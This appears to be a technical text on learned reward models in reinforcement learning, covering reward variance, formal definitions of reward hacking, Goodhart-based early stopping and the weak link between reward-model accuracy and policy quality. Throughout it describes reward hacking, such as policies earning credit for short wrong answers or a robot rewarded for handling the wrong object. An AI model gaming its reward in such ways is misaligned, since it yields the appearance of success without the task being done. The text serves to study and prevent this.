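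An automatic check on the reward model may miss a constant shift in the learned reward. The ranking test that Wang and colleagues propose as a substitute for policy training deliberately ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. That is right for the infinitely long tasks in their theory, where a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. In tasks that can end early, such a test would give the same score to two rewards that differ only by a constant, even if one makes the robot hurry and the other makes it wait.

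Language models mostly avoid this problem because each answer receives one score, whatever its length, so adding a constant raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. Comparisons also do not determine other features of the reward. For example, different rewards can fit the same comparisons equally well under different link functions. These differences usually have subtler effects than keeping a robot from reaching its destination.

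### Rewards that rank well and teach slowly

A learned reward can also fail because its scores differ too little for the search to make much progress. A policy gradient depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Suppose a policy gives two answers equal probability, and two reward models both rank the answers correctly. If one model scores them 1 and 0 and the other scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the first update shifts the odds fifty times as much under the first model as under the second.

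In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the lower bound on that time tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that gives widely different scores to one language model's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

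Their main experiment isolated the effect by building a reward model with a perfect ranking and low variance. A large reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, and the researchers compressed its scores without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own answers. All the scores were on a common scale. These are four of the seven rewards they used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model:

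| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. Later, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving before those trained on the true reward, and their true reward could fall. Which reward produces the better policy can therefore change during a single run.

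Simple compression may be easy to correct. A higher learning rate would compensate for it if the KL penalty is adjusted to match, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should undo it. Compression does not affect CMA-ES. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. None of these remedies makes an inaccurate reward useful. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest true gain.

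Policy gradients can also get stuck for a long time even when the reward is correct. Shang and colleagues consider a policy that rarely produces the best answer and often produces a mediocre one. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Because the mediocre answer is above average, the policy first concentrates on it, and the best answer becomes even rarer. If a mistaken reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy concentrates on the best one without this delay. Besides shaping, this is a second way a learned reward can work better than the true one.

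The same researchers found the effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. They gave it either half a mark for each instruction it followed or one mark only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier to begin with, half marks could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. This is only a tendency, and in some other cases half marks worked while the all-or-nothing reward taught the model nothing, presumably because it succeeded too rarely.

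### Which rewards are hackable

With so many ways to go wrong, one might hope to identify learned rewards that are safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true return.

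"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy rewards.

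This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, while another cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0.4, but the second has the higher true return, at 1.4 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. Other unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies, but the possible weights of a neural network define a very large number of policies.

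Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, so the definition can't separate good learned rewards from bad ones. They acknowledge that it also doesn't predict whether a search will find the policies that make a reward hackable. It gives a very good policy with a low proxy score the same weight as a very bad policy with a high one, although a search on the proxy is unlikely to find the good policy.

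*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of hacking. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and optimizing the proxy counts as hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true return than the base policy. The learned reward in the three-action example is hackable by this standard despite its correlation of 0.92. A language model that has passed its peak gold score but is still better than before training has not hacked its reward, though it has been trained too long.

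A combination of sound rewards can also be hackable. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. The sum gave a short wrong answer as much credit as a long correct one, and short answers are easier to produce than correct ones. The model's chance of a correct answer in four attempts was 0.220, compared with 0.581 when it was rewarded for brevity only if its answer was correct.

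### Stopping before the true return falls

If nearly every proxy is hackable, it is useful to know how far one can be optimised safely. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to answer this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so each reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies, and a policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a search that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction at first raises both returns. When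 the search reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true return.

A simplified example has two quantities, useful detail and padding. The proxy pays 1 for each unit of either. The true reward pays 1 for detail and −0.5 for padding. Only one unit of detail is available, but three of padding:

| Stage | Detail | Padding | Proxy return | True return |
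|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detail runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

The proxy and its error stayed the same. The true return fell because the search had run out of changes that increased both the proxy reward and the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy vector)

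where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. In the example, the proxy vector has length 1.41 and the actual angle is 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The first stage gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so the rule stops the search when detail runs out. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91 and the search would continue. That would be safe, because the second stage lies at 45 degrees to the proxy, and any true reward within 40 degrees of the proxy must still rise along it.

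The researchers tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, with 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. With it, the fall never occurred, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as the return might fall under any true reward within the angle, even though it would still be rising under most of them. The 19.3 per cent figure does not show how often learned rewards fail, because the researchers made their proxies by blending random reward functions.

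In practice, θ is hard to know. If the designer's bound on θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which would mean collecting more of the evidence that was already scarce. The rule also requires each policy's frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large tasks. A KL penalty stops a language model early without using any of this information, so it can't guarantee that it stops at the right point.

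### Held-out accuracy as a predictor

Before training a policy, developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra argued that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Accuracy was then typically at most 60 to 75 per cent. Later experiments largely support their argument, although how well accuracy predicts policy quality depends on the search method.

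Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, strongly predict how well the models perform in best-of-n sampling, as expected, since best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models, which a single accuracy score for the reward model can't capture.

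In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on other answers, 0.83 for reward variance, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlations are little evidence that less accurate reward models are generally better.

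In a broader test, Shang and colleagues trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, with ArmoRM again as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then tried a version of accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives a policy's answers an average score of 5, but gives 2 to a good answer and 3 to a worse one. The ranking is wrong, but both answers are below average, so training will tend to make both less likely. Ignoring such errors usually improved the prediction, but the correlation remained weak. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, so errors on rare outputs are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so little in these runs.

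Overall accuracy also averages over mistakes that differ greatly in importance. *CriticHack* (2026) finds that, when robot policies are trained with reward models that judge images, a model with good overall accuracy can still give high scores to runs in which the robot handles the wrong object. Early in training, real successes and wrong-object failures increased together, so even a rising success rate did not show that the reward was sound.

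The usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why. It multiplies each outcome's original probability by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose 40 per cent of runs succeed and score 0.8, and 40 per cent fail plainly and score 0.2. The other 20 per cent handle the wrong object, and half of those score 0.5 and half 1.0. The wrong-object runs average 0.75, which is below the successes but well above the overall average of 0.55:

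| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong object | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| β = 0.3 | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| β = 0.05 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average. As optimisation gets strong, only the highest scores matter, and here they all come from wrong-object runs. In one of the cases that *CriticHack* analyses, wrong-object runs also had the highest scores, and strong optimisation lowered the robot's success rate.
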